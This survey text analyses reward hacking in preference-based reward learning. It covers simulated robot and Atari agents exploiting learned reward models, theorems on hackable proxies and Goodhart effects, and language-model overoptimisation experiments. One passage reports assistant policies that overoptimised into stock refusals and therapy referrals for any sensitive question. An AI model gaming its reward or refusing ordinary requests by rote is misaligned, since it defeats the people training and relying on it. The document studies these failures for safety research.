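In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) looked for cases where a reward model predicts preferences accurately but an agent trained on it still performs badly. They studied three simulated tasks, in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target (Reacher), a robot brings a spoon of food to a person's mouth (Feeding), and a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm (Itch Scratching).

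The training data came from an expert policy whose rate of random actions varied from 0% to 100%. The largest dataset contained 324 recorded episodes, and a program compared every pair by true reward, which gave 52,326 labels. The experimenters trained a reward network on these labels, froze it, and trained an agent on it for a million steps. The table compares this agent with one trained on the true reward, averaged over three runs. Each pair of numbers gives the result for the agent trained on the learned reward first.

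| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277 / 124 | −27 / 129 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47 / 248 | 1% / 97% |

In all three tasks, the reward model scored the bad agent above the good one, so a failure to learn can't explain the bad agent's behavior. These results are therefore clearer evidence of gaming than those from the HalfCheetah relearners.

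The Feeding result shows how a small error in the data can lead to strange behaviour. Let d be the distance from the mouth to the spoon along one axis, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward falls as the absolute value of d grows. But in almost all training episodes, the spoon stayed in front of the face, where d equals its absolute value, so the reward model learned to favour a lower d. That is correct until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the predicted reward keeps rising as the spoon moves past it and behind the person's head.

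In Reacher, the agent folded its arm and spun very fast. Joint speed was slightly correlated with the true reward in the training data, and the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This did little harm at ordinary speeds, but the agent spun so fast that the speed term raised its reward above what it would have earned by reaching the target. In testing, the reward model had correctly given lower rewards to episodes with a folded arm, but none of those episodes involved spinning that fast.

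Tien and colleagues then changed the conditions one at a time. Removing inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance on Reacher. It didn't help in Feeding, where the reward model was wrong about an input that is part of the goal, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. In a separate Feeding experiment, the success rate was 97% when the reward model had all the relevant inputs and 4% when it had no information about the food. In the second case, the robot spilled the food before bringing the spoon to the mouth.

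Increasing the number of labelled comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success in Feeding from 6% to 60%, but success in Itch Scratching stayed below 2%. Enlarging the reward network did not reliably help either. In one case, it reduced the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards from 0.233 to 0.210 on the training data, but increased it from 0.598 to 0.707 on the behaviour of the agent trained with the learned reward. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was a poor predictor of the agent's behaviour throughout, and some models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

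These reward models were trained under harsher conditions than those in the Atari test, because none of their labels came from an agent while it was learning. Tien and colleagues therefore also tried online feedback. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten episodes from the current agent, added comparisons among these episodes and between them and the old ones, and updated both the reward model and the agent. The agent still performed poorly, although the reward model's test error remained very low. They call this test preliminary, but it suggests that online feedback will not always correct a reward model as it appeared to in Atari.

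HalfCheetah was a partial exception. With 780 comparisons, the reward model scored a bad agent above a good one, as in the other tasks. With 7,140 it scored them about equally, and with 52,326 it scored the good agent higher. The true reward in HalfCheetah depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is included directly in the reward model's input. The agent trained with the 52,326-comparison model still ran badly, which Tien and colleagues attribute to a failure of reinforcement learning. Some of McKinney and colleagues' relearners may have failed in the same way, which is another reason for caution about the low returns they found in this environment.

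### Tests from 2026

Researchers continue to find the same problem in simulated control. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) builds on Tien and colleagues' finding about irrelevant inputs and proposes asking people to state the reasons for their preferences.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) also uses a frozen reward model as a baseline. In one run of the Ant task, the agent exploited the model severely. Its predicted return rose far above any return possible under the true reward, while its true performance collapsed. Because this happened in only one run, the effect on the average was small and not statistically significant. In the Absent Supervisor gridworld, the agent did far worse than one trained on the true reward, but its observed return was also low, which suggests that the reward model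 was inaccurate rather than successfully exploited.

*CriticHack* (2026) examines reward models that score a robot's work from images. In its simulated drawer task, before reinforcement learning, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and failed by acting on the wrong object in 14.1%. Both rates rose in all five runs trained on Robometer, a learned visual reward model. Five other runs, trained on the simulator's record of task completion, raised success at least as much but left the rate of wrong-object failures unchanged. The task, layout and training algorithm were the same, so the difference must come from the reward. Both rates also rose in three runs with another visual reward model, RoboReward-8B.

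This kind of gaming is harder to notice than a collapsing Atari score because the robot got better at its task overall. An experimenter who recorded only the success rate would have seen steady progress.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, identify a possible source of such errors. Many robot reward models estimate how much of a task the robot appears to have completed, and this estimate may stay high after a wrong move. They report less reward hacking with their model, which compares each movement with the change that a successful attempt would produce. Their model is frozen, so using a frozen reward model does not always lead to serious gaming, although this evidence comes from the developers' own evaluation.

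### Cost and frequency

Agents found these loopholes with very little computing power. The frozen Atari runs used as many steps as the ordinary ones, which already needed little compute. Tien and colleagues trained their agents for a million steps, one-fiftieth as many as in the Atari runs. Judging by its layer sizes, their reward network for Reacher had only about 10,000 weights.

A network that small, trained on a few hundred episodes, may well have more errors than a large one trained on varied data. Tien and colleagues also chose their three main tasks because reward models fail on them, so three failures out of three don't show how common such failures are. The Atari test, with three collapses in nine games, comes closer to measuring that, but it used one frozen reward model per game, and the experimenters had picked the three affected games for their difficulty. The Ant result shows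 that gaming can vary from run to run with the same method and task. McKinney and colleagues warn that changes that help at this scale, such as averaging several reward networks, may not help at a larger one.

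## The argument from limited optimisation and what theory says about it

Agents found serious errors in small reward models once the labels stopped coming. The agents in the successes of 2016 to 2018 might have found some too if they had trained for longer. That possibility is the basis of an argument against drawing comfort from their results:

1. A learned reward model gives a high score to some bad behaviour.
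2. Weak optimisation rarely finds that behaviour, while strong optimisation usually does.
3. The early studies optimised weakly.
4. Their success is therefore poor evidence about what stronger training would do.

The conclusion concerns evidence only. Someone can accept it without believing that stronger training will lead to gaming.

### Who has made the argument

Skalse and colleagues came close to making the argument from limited optimisation in 2022. They acknowledged that reward hacking has "usually been avoidable in practice", but concluded from their theorems that learned rewards can almost certainly be hacked. In their view, engineers who train on such rewards have to restrict either the policies available to the agent or the amount of optimisation.

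Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of the argument in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They hypothesise, but do not prove, that strong search pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, because high scores are easier to get there. If so, a shortcut that looks harmless in a controlled test can become a massive failure at scale.

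Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a formal version of this argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their agent knows its environment and fully maximises a fixed proxy reward that depends only on outcomes. They give conditions under which such an agent does far worse than one that acts at random. They point out that a robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary function of its camera images would rearrange the world to increase that function's value. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results. Making full capability safe would require the designer to supply an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. The result assumes a fixed reward function, so it does not cover a reward model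 that keeps receiving labels while the agent trains.

All three works concern reward functions in general, so the argument applies to the successes cited in 2018 only if those studies optimised weakly.

### One loophole in a thousand outputs

A small calculation shows how the argument is supposed to work. Suppose that one output in 1,000 is a loophole with a proxy reward of 100 and a true value of 0. Every other output has a proxy reward equal to its true value, which follows a standard normal distribution. Best-of-n draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

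The probability that none of the n outputs is a loophole is 0.999ⁿ. In that case, best-of-n selects the best of n normal draws, which has an average value of 1.54 for n = 10 and 2.51 for n = 100. If the draws include a loophole, best-of-n selects it, and its true value is 0. The average true value is therefore 0.999ⁿ times the average of the best normal draw.

| n | Chance of selecting a loophole | Average proxy reward | Average true value | Average true value if there were no loophole |
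|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 11.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 64.4 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 100 | almost 0 | 3.9 |

The true value peaks near n = 130, when best-of-n selects a loophole only 12% of the time. If loopholes made up one output in a million, the peak would come at about n = 50,000.

An experimenter who stops at n = 10 gets an average true value of 1.52 with the loophole and 1.54 without it. The experimenter can't tell from such similar results whether the reward model has the loophole, so success under weak optimisation is poor evidence that it doesn't.

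*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for best-of-n on mathematics problems, but whether this pattern occurs depends on the kind of error in the proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. It scores every output wrongly but ranks them all correctly, so selecting by it can't do systematic harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four patterns for the true reward as selection grows stronger: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and a fall followed by a rise.

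### How well the premises hold

There is good evidence that learned reward models overrate some bad behaviour. The frozen Atari models did this in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, as did the models that Tien and colleagues trained for simulated robots. An agent can exploit only errors that raise its score. A reward model that underrates some good behaviour may instead make the agent perform worse.

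Weak optimisation is more likely to find the reward model's errors when they are common in the behaviour that the agent tries. If one output in five were a loophole, best-of-n would select one 89% of the time at n = 10. Tien and colleagues' agents needed only a million training steps to find their loopholes, so a short run does not guarantee safety.

The early studies had small computing budgets, even for the time, but the argument from limited optimisation depends on whether their training was too weak to find the errors in the reward models. The frozen-model test showed that training was strong enough in three of the nine Atari games, so insufficient training remains a possible explanation only for the other six.

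### Two rival explanations

One rival explanation is that online feedback fixed the loopholes as the agents found them. Leike and colleagues list online feedback first among their approaches to reward hacking, arguing that a person can spot an exploit and correct it.

The loophole example shows why this could work well. If a person labels 20 random outputs from the starting policy, there is a 2% chance that at least one contains the loophole. If each output is instead selected by best-of-100, the chance is 86%, because selection makes the loophole about 95 times as common. Stronger optimisation therefore exposes an error to annotators sooner, provided that someone labels the optimised behaviour and recognises the error. People do not always recognise it, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object.

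The other rival explanation is that the agent could reach few bad inputs in simple environments, so it would have had little to exploit even with further training.

The three explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes one condition of a successful run. The table shows what each would predict if it were the whole explanation.

| Change to the run | Limited optimisation | Online feedback | Simple environment |
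|---|---|---|---|
| Train for much longer, with new labels arriving at the same rate per step | Gaming appears | No gaming | No gaming |
| Train for the same time on a frozen reward model | No gaming | Gaming appears | No gaming |
| Train for the same time in a richer environment | Little change | No gaming if annotators recognise the exploits | Gaming appears |

The effect of more computing power depends on how engineers use it and on which explanation of the successes is correct. If limited optimisation explains them, longer training alone leads to gaming, even in Pong. If online feedback explains them, the result depends on whether labelling keeps pace with training. Computing power can grow much faster than the hours of human labelling, and each exploit then lasts for more training steps before anyone corrects it. If the simplicity of the environments explains them, extra training in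 the same environments is harmless, and the danger comes from applying the extra power to richer tasks.

The frozen-model test supports online feedback as the explanation in the three games where the score collapsed, but it can't distinguish between the other two explanations in the remaining six. More than one explanation can also be true. A richer environment probably contains more hard-to-find loopholes, which would show up only under stronger optimisation.

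### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Skalse and colleagues asked which proxy rewards are safe under any amount of optimisation. They call a proxy reward and a true reward "hackable" if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy reward but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable if the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or not. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

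If the robot can act at random, the proxy that covers the attic and the bedroom becomes hackable too. One policy always cleans the attic and nothing else, for a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Another cleans the attic 90% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, for a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, even though its true reward is lower.

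Skalse and colleagues proved that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or treat them all as equal. This is because a policy's expected reward is a sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. If these weights can vary freely, even within a small region, and two rewards disagree about any ranking, some small change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. The theorem still holds if the agent is restricted to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, but not if it is restricted to a finite list of policies, for which a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

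This result gives the limited-optimisation argument less support than it appears to. A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the difference is tiny or training would never reach them. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, yet the existence of a policy that does so would still count against the proxy. They write that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem makes some error all but certain, but it does not show how much optimisation an agent needs to reach that error.

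### Why the true reward turns down, and when to stop

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) link the danger to the amount of optimisation. They treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. Training moves the point in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest.

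If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, training at first raises both. The point then reaches a face of the solid, where some action frequency can go no lower, and has to continue along that face, which may lower the true reward. Each further face turns the path to a wider angle from the proxy's direction, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as training goes on.

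Experiments measured how often this happens in sampled gridworlds, from two by two to fourteen by fourteen cells, and in other small environments. Each true reward was paired with proxies at varying distances from it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so small size alone does not make a gridworld safe. This figure is not an estimate for learned rewards, because the proxies were random mixtures of reward functions, and a reward model trained on labels may have quite different errors.

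The same geometry gives a rule for stopping early. Suppose the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction can lower the true reward only if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos φ < sin θ. The proxy reward gained per unit of movement is proportional to cos φ, so the engineer can track that rate and stop when it falls below sin θ times its initial value. This threshold is 50% of the initial rate when θ is 30 degrees and about 17% when θ is 10 degrees.

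In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment, because it stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward within the angle could fall. The guarantee requires a correct upper bound on the angle, which is hard to obtain for a learned reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of training data or from expert judgements. If the estimate is too small, the agent may do as badly as it would without the rule.

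### Heavy and light tails

The effect of optimisation also depends on how much larger the reward model's biggest errors are than the rest. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that extreme gaps between a measure and the goal behind it can make optimising the measure harmful to the goal. They also proved that the outcome depends on how quickly the probability of a gap falls as the size of the gap increases.

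Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, apply the same idea to language model training. They write the proxy reward U as the sum of the true reward V and an error X. Training usually maximises the average proxy reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The penalty is meant to keep the policy near outputs that the reward model scores accurately.

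Their first theorems show that the penalty can fail when the proxy reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose that this probability is 1/t³ under the starting policy. A new policy behaves like the old one 99% of the time, and in the other 1% it produces outputs with a proxy reward above 1,000. This raises the average proxy reward by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of roughly 0.15 nats. If the new policy instead produces outputs with a proxy reward above one million, but only once in 100,000 times, the gain is at least as large and the KL divergence is about 0.0003 nats. The policy and its true reward have hardly changed, but the average proxy reward can be arbitrarily high.

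With a light tail, the KL divergence doesn't shrink in this way. If the probability of a value above t is e⁻ᵗ, the same gain of 10 requires about 10 nats at either threshold. At the higher threshold, the policy needs extreme outputs less often, but those outputs are also rarer under the starting policy, and the two effects on the divergence roughly cancel.

The heavy-tail theorem proves that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues accept that training may not find them and that a bounded reward function rules them out.

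They also proved that strong optimisation does not always make the true reward collapse. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the average true reward grow without limit.

In a simple case, the proxy is the sum of the true reward and an independent error, both with standard normal distributions. On average, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward. Best-of-n gives an average true reward of 1.1 at n = 10, 1.8 at n = 100, 2.3 at n = 1,000 and 2.7 at n = 10,000.

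This reward model ranks two random outputs correctly only 75% of the time. The model with one loophole in 1,000 outputs does so 99.9% of the time, yet it leads to collapse. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons is therefore a poor guide to what happens under strong optimisation, as Tien and colleagues also found with simulated robots.

Whether the error is independent of true value matters as much as how heavy its tail is. The loophole's error is never more than 100, so it has no heavy tail in Kwa and colleagues' sense. The collapse happens because the error falls only on outputs with a true value of 0. Suppose the same bonus of 100 went to a random one in 1,000 outputs, regardless of their true value. Best-of-n would still favour outputs with the bonus, but a large enough sample would contain several of them, and best-of-n would select the one with the highest true value. The average true value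 would fall to about 0.9 at n = 3,000, then recover to 1.5 at n = 10,000 and 2.5 at n = 100,000.

This curve changes direction twice, but Khalaf and colleagues state that under best-of-n the true reward changes direction at most once if it is bounded and non-negative. Capping the reward values and adding a constant to keep them above zero would preserve both changes, so their theorem seems to need a further condition.

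Error in the proxy reward can also cause harm even if it averages zero at every level of true reward. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. The outputs with the highest proxy rewards are then mostly mediocre ones with large positive errors. The average true reward is about 0.74 among outputs with a proxy reward above 1, but only about 0.34 among those with a proxy reward above 3.

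*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and considers a case where large errors tend to occur with small true values. In this case, optimisation drives the true value towards zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail, so a light tail is not protective by itself.

Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found most of the results consistent with light tails. They think the errors are probably not independent of the true reward, which would explain why other researchers have still measured overoptimisation in language models. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has succeeded so far.

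### Low error on the training data

A reward model can have a low average error on its training data and still lead an agent to behave badly, because the average gives little weight to behaviour that is rare in the data. If the average error is ε and every behaviour makes up at least a fraction p of the data, no behaviour's error can exceed ε/p, so a low average error guarantees less when the rarest behaviour is rarer.

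On a board of 100 cells where each cell supplies at least 0.1% of the data, an average error of 0.0001 means that the error in any cell is at most 0.1. The policy with the highest proxy reward then falls short of the best possible policy by at most 0.2 per step. This guarantee helps explain why small environments can be safe. For a language model, almost every possible paragraph has a probability so close to zero that the same bound is useless.

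In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan start from this weakness. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, such as the one that produced the labelled data. The two rewards may differ by any amount on behaviour that the base policy rarely shows. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimising the proxy brings the true reward below that of the base policy.

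Their main theorem limits the damage for policies that stay close to the base policy. Let r be the correlation, and measure each reward's improvement over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence. It is the ratio of how often the new policy does something to how often the base policy does it, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. The new policy must not do anything that the base policy never does. With a correlation of 0.9 and a χ² of 0.1, for example, a proxy gain of more than 0.14 standard deviations guarantees some true gain.

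In the example with one loophole in 1,000 outputs, the correlation between proxy and true value is 0.30. A policy that always produces the loophole has a χ² of 999 and raises the proxy by 30.1 standard deviations. The square-root term is also 30.1, so the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least zero. The actual gain is exactly zero, so the bound can't be improved for this case.

The theorem concerns how often the agent reaches each situation, whereas the usual KL penalty compares the choices that two policies make in the same situation. Small differences in those choices can add up over time. One of Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments simulates patients with diabetes and uses a proxy reward that puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy by the usual measure but takes the patient's glucose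 far outside the healthy range. The base policy's true reward was about −73,000, and training without a penalty brought it down to −599,000. The best KL penalty on actions only matched the base policy's −73,000. The best χ² penalty on situations and actions gave −48,000, close to the −43,000 of an agent trained on the true reward.

The two ways of measuring distance are equivalent when a language model writes a single response, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ when models use tools or hold long conversations.

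The theorem offers little reassurance about the early agents if the base policy is the random one they started from. A good Pong player spends its time in situations that a random player almost never reaches, so χ² is presumably enormous and the bound useless. Measured by distance from the starting policy, these agents were heavily optimised. With online feedback, the base policy can instead be the one that produced the latest labels. Each round of training moves the agent only a short way from that policy, so the bound could remain useful from round to round as long as fresh labels keep the correlation high.

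## Experiments that vary the amount of optimisation

If the argument from limited optimisation is right about a particular reward model, optimising harder against it should eventually lower the true reward. Researchers can test this by freezing the reward model, optimising against it to different degrees, and measuring the true reward each time. Since 2020, they have done so mainly with language models.

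### Summaries judged by people

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on paid labellers' comparisons of summaries. To vary the optimisation pressure, they trained policies on one frozen reward model with KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones the posts' authors had written.

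Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under stronger optimisation, the labellers' approval fell further and further below what the reward model predicted, until the model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. The test covered only one task and used an earlier version of the reward model behind the paper's main results. But people judged the summaries, so the fall can't be an artefact of an automatic judge.

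The same researchers compared their reward models with ROUGE, a programmed measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Under best-of-n selection, summary quality peaked after less optimisation with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from a model trained only on human-written examples, but on about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from a policy trained on human feedback. The learned reward models agreed with labellers on 62% of the latter comparisons.

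The paper's main policies performed well. Labellers preferred summaries from the largest one, which has 6.7 billion parameters, to human-written ones about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length. But there was some sign that the reward model overvalued length. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The policies learned to write longer summaries, and length explains about a third of the largest policy's advantage over a model trained only on examples. Some of the extra length may have been useful, since longer summaries can cover more of the post.

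### A large reward model in place of people

Tracing such a curve precisely takes many human judgements at every level of optimisation. Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose score they defined as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses to a broad range of written instructions, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels and tested them on the other 10,000.

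Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that the gold model is larger than the proxies to imitate the real situation, where human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

In most of the experiments, the policy was a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters that had already learned from human demonstrations. The experimenters optimised it against a frozen proxy, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and recorded the gold reward along the way. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let R be the average gold reward, set to zero at the start. Two formulas fit the results:

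Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α controls the early rise, and β controls how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the reward model and the method.

The square root is used because an earlier study of chat assistants, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), found that the reward model's score rose roughly linearly with d. For a small change to the policy, the reward changes in proportion to the size of the change, while the KL divergence changes in proportion to its square. The change in reward is therefore proportional to the square root of the KL divergence.

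Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is a stronger test than fitting a curve to existing data. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues say it probably fails near the start of training. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which eventually grows roughly in proportion to d.

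### Where the gold reward peaks

The peak lies where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, R = αd − βd², so the slope is α − 2βd, and the peak is at

d = α/2β

Substituting d = α/2β into the formula gives a peak gold reward of α²/4β. (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives the maximum score as α/2β, which is the value of d at the peak.) The gold reward returns to its starting value at d = α/β, twice the distance to the peak.

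For reinforcement learning, R = αd − βd log d, and the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

At the peak, the reward is β times d. The gain falls back to zero when log d = α/β, at a distance e (about 2.7) times the distance to the peak.

With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 1.25, where d = 1/0.4 = 2.5. That is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. At 60,000 samples, d is 3.16 and the gold reward is 1.16, 7% below the peak, so an experimenter could search far past the peak and notice little harm. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples.

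The table adds three more invented cases to show how much depends on β.

| Method | α | β | d at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak | KL when the gain is gone (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 25 | 2.5 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 | 148 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.3 | 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 | 786 |

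Under best-of-n, halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and the peak's height. Under reinforcement learning, the distance to the peak has β in an exponent, so reducing β by a quarter multiplies the KL divergence at the peak by five.

Reinforcement learning can also increase d much faster than best-of-n. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. By the formula, a run that continues for 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach the peak loses everything it had gained. With best-of-n, the computation needed to increase d grows exponentially, which gives some protection against optimising too much.

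When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike than when they plotted it against KL divergence. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward but reached a higher peak gold reward.

### Larger reward models, more labels and a larger policy

With the policy and the number of labels held fixed, larger proxies gave a higher gold reward, and the coefficients changed smoothly with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy, so that only β fell as the proxy grew. At d = 1, log d is zero, so the formula gives the same gold reward for a proxy of 3 million parameters as for one of 3 billion, and the two differ only later. If the formula holds that close to the start, a short run can't show whether a reward model is fragile or robust, which matters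 for interpreting the early successes.

More labels also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, though the coefficients followed no formula as clean as the one for size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Going over the same labels again did not help. A proxy that always predicts 50% has an average penalty of 0.693 on new comparisons. Training once on 2,000 comparisons brought this down to 0.686, and training four times on the same 2,000 brought it to 0.684. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. (These figures are averages over proxies of different sizes.)

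Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal loss on new comparisons would be equally robust, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. Tien and colleagues found no such regularity in simulated robots. This may be because Gao and colleagues' test comparisons came from the policy they went on to optimise, while the robot test data contained little of the behaviour that the trained agents later produced.

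Gao and colleagues expected a policy of 6 billion parameters to overoptimise faster than one of 1.2 billion. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The result held with proxies of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, as they acknowledge, and both policies were too weak to attempt anything like deliberate manipulation of the proxy.

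In further runs, the experimenters added a KL penalty of varying strength. It had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The experimenters caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

### What a synthetic gold standard leaves out

The labels in this set-up are right by definition, whereas human labels can be wrong, as they were for the robot hand. Gao and colleagues call the absence of labelling errors the main limitation of their work. They measured only the overoptimisation that comes from the proxy's failure to match the gold model, so training on human labels could go wrong in other ways too.

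The gold model also makes errors. One test prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the proxy selected the traditional answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it selected an answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it selected an answer about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore rated the most heavily optimised answer highest, although a person who knew the riddle would prefer the sponge.

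Errors like this matter most if the proxy and the gold model share them. Both are GPT-3 networks, and the proxy learned from the gold model's labels. Optimisation could exploit a shared error without producing a gap between the two scores, so the experiment would understate the damage. Gao and colleagues accept that correlation between reward models might prevent their results from applying to real settings. They saw visually similar curves in one other environment, where a language model answers questions using a web browser.

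Bai and colleagues had tried a different substitute for human judges. They split a set of human labels for conversations with an assistant in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies on one reward model and scored them with the other. The policies and reward models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In every case, the two reward models' scores agreed closely early in training but diverged later, with the model not used for training giving the lower score. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

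A gap between the two scores shows that the policy has exploited errors specific to the reward model it trained on. Both scores can rise while the gap widens, so a gap does not show that the policy got worse. The comparison also does not reveal errors common to both reward models, which learned from the same pool of labellers. The KL penalty had little effect on these results, because a divergence of 100 nats, more than the policies usually reached, reduced the reward by only 0.1 points.

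Bai and colleagues also asked people to compare policies from different stages of training. People judged that the policies improved significantly, but not by the amount the reward model predicted. Bai and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to a shift in the data distribution. Their comparisons therefore support a weaker conclusion than those of Stiennon and colleagues, who found that human preference fell.

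An earlier stage of the assistant project produced a clearer case of overoptimisation. Many policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The cause was the harmlessness data, which the researchers had collected by asking people to provoke the assistant and then pick the more harmful of two responses. The reward model learned what to avoid, but not what a thoughtful answer to a harmful request looks like, so a stock refusal or referral scored very well. The same policies were still underoptimised for helpfulness. A single training run can therefore overoptimise one objective while underoptimising another, and an average over both would hide this. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

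### Methods without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from a mathematical fact about training with a KL penalty of weight λ. For any reward r, the best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ), where π₀ is the starting policy. Solving for the reward gives

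r(y) = λ log [π(y) / π₀(y)] + a constant

The constant is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. DPO puts this expression for the reward into the usual loss for predicting comparisons and trains the policy to reduce that loss, so the policy in effect serves as its own reward model.

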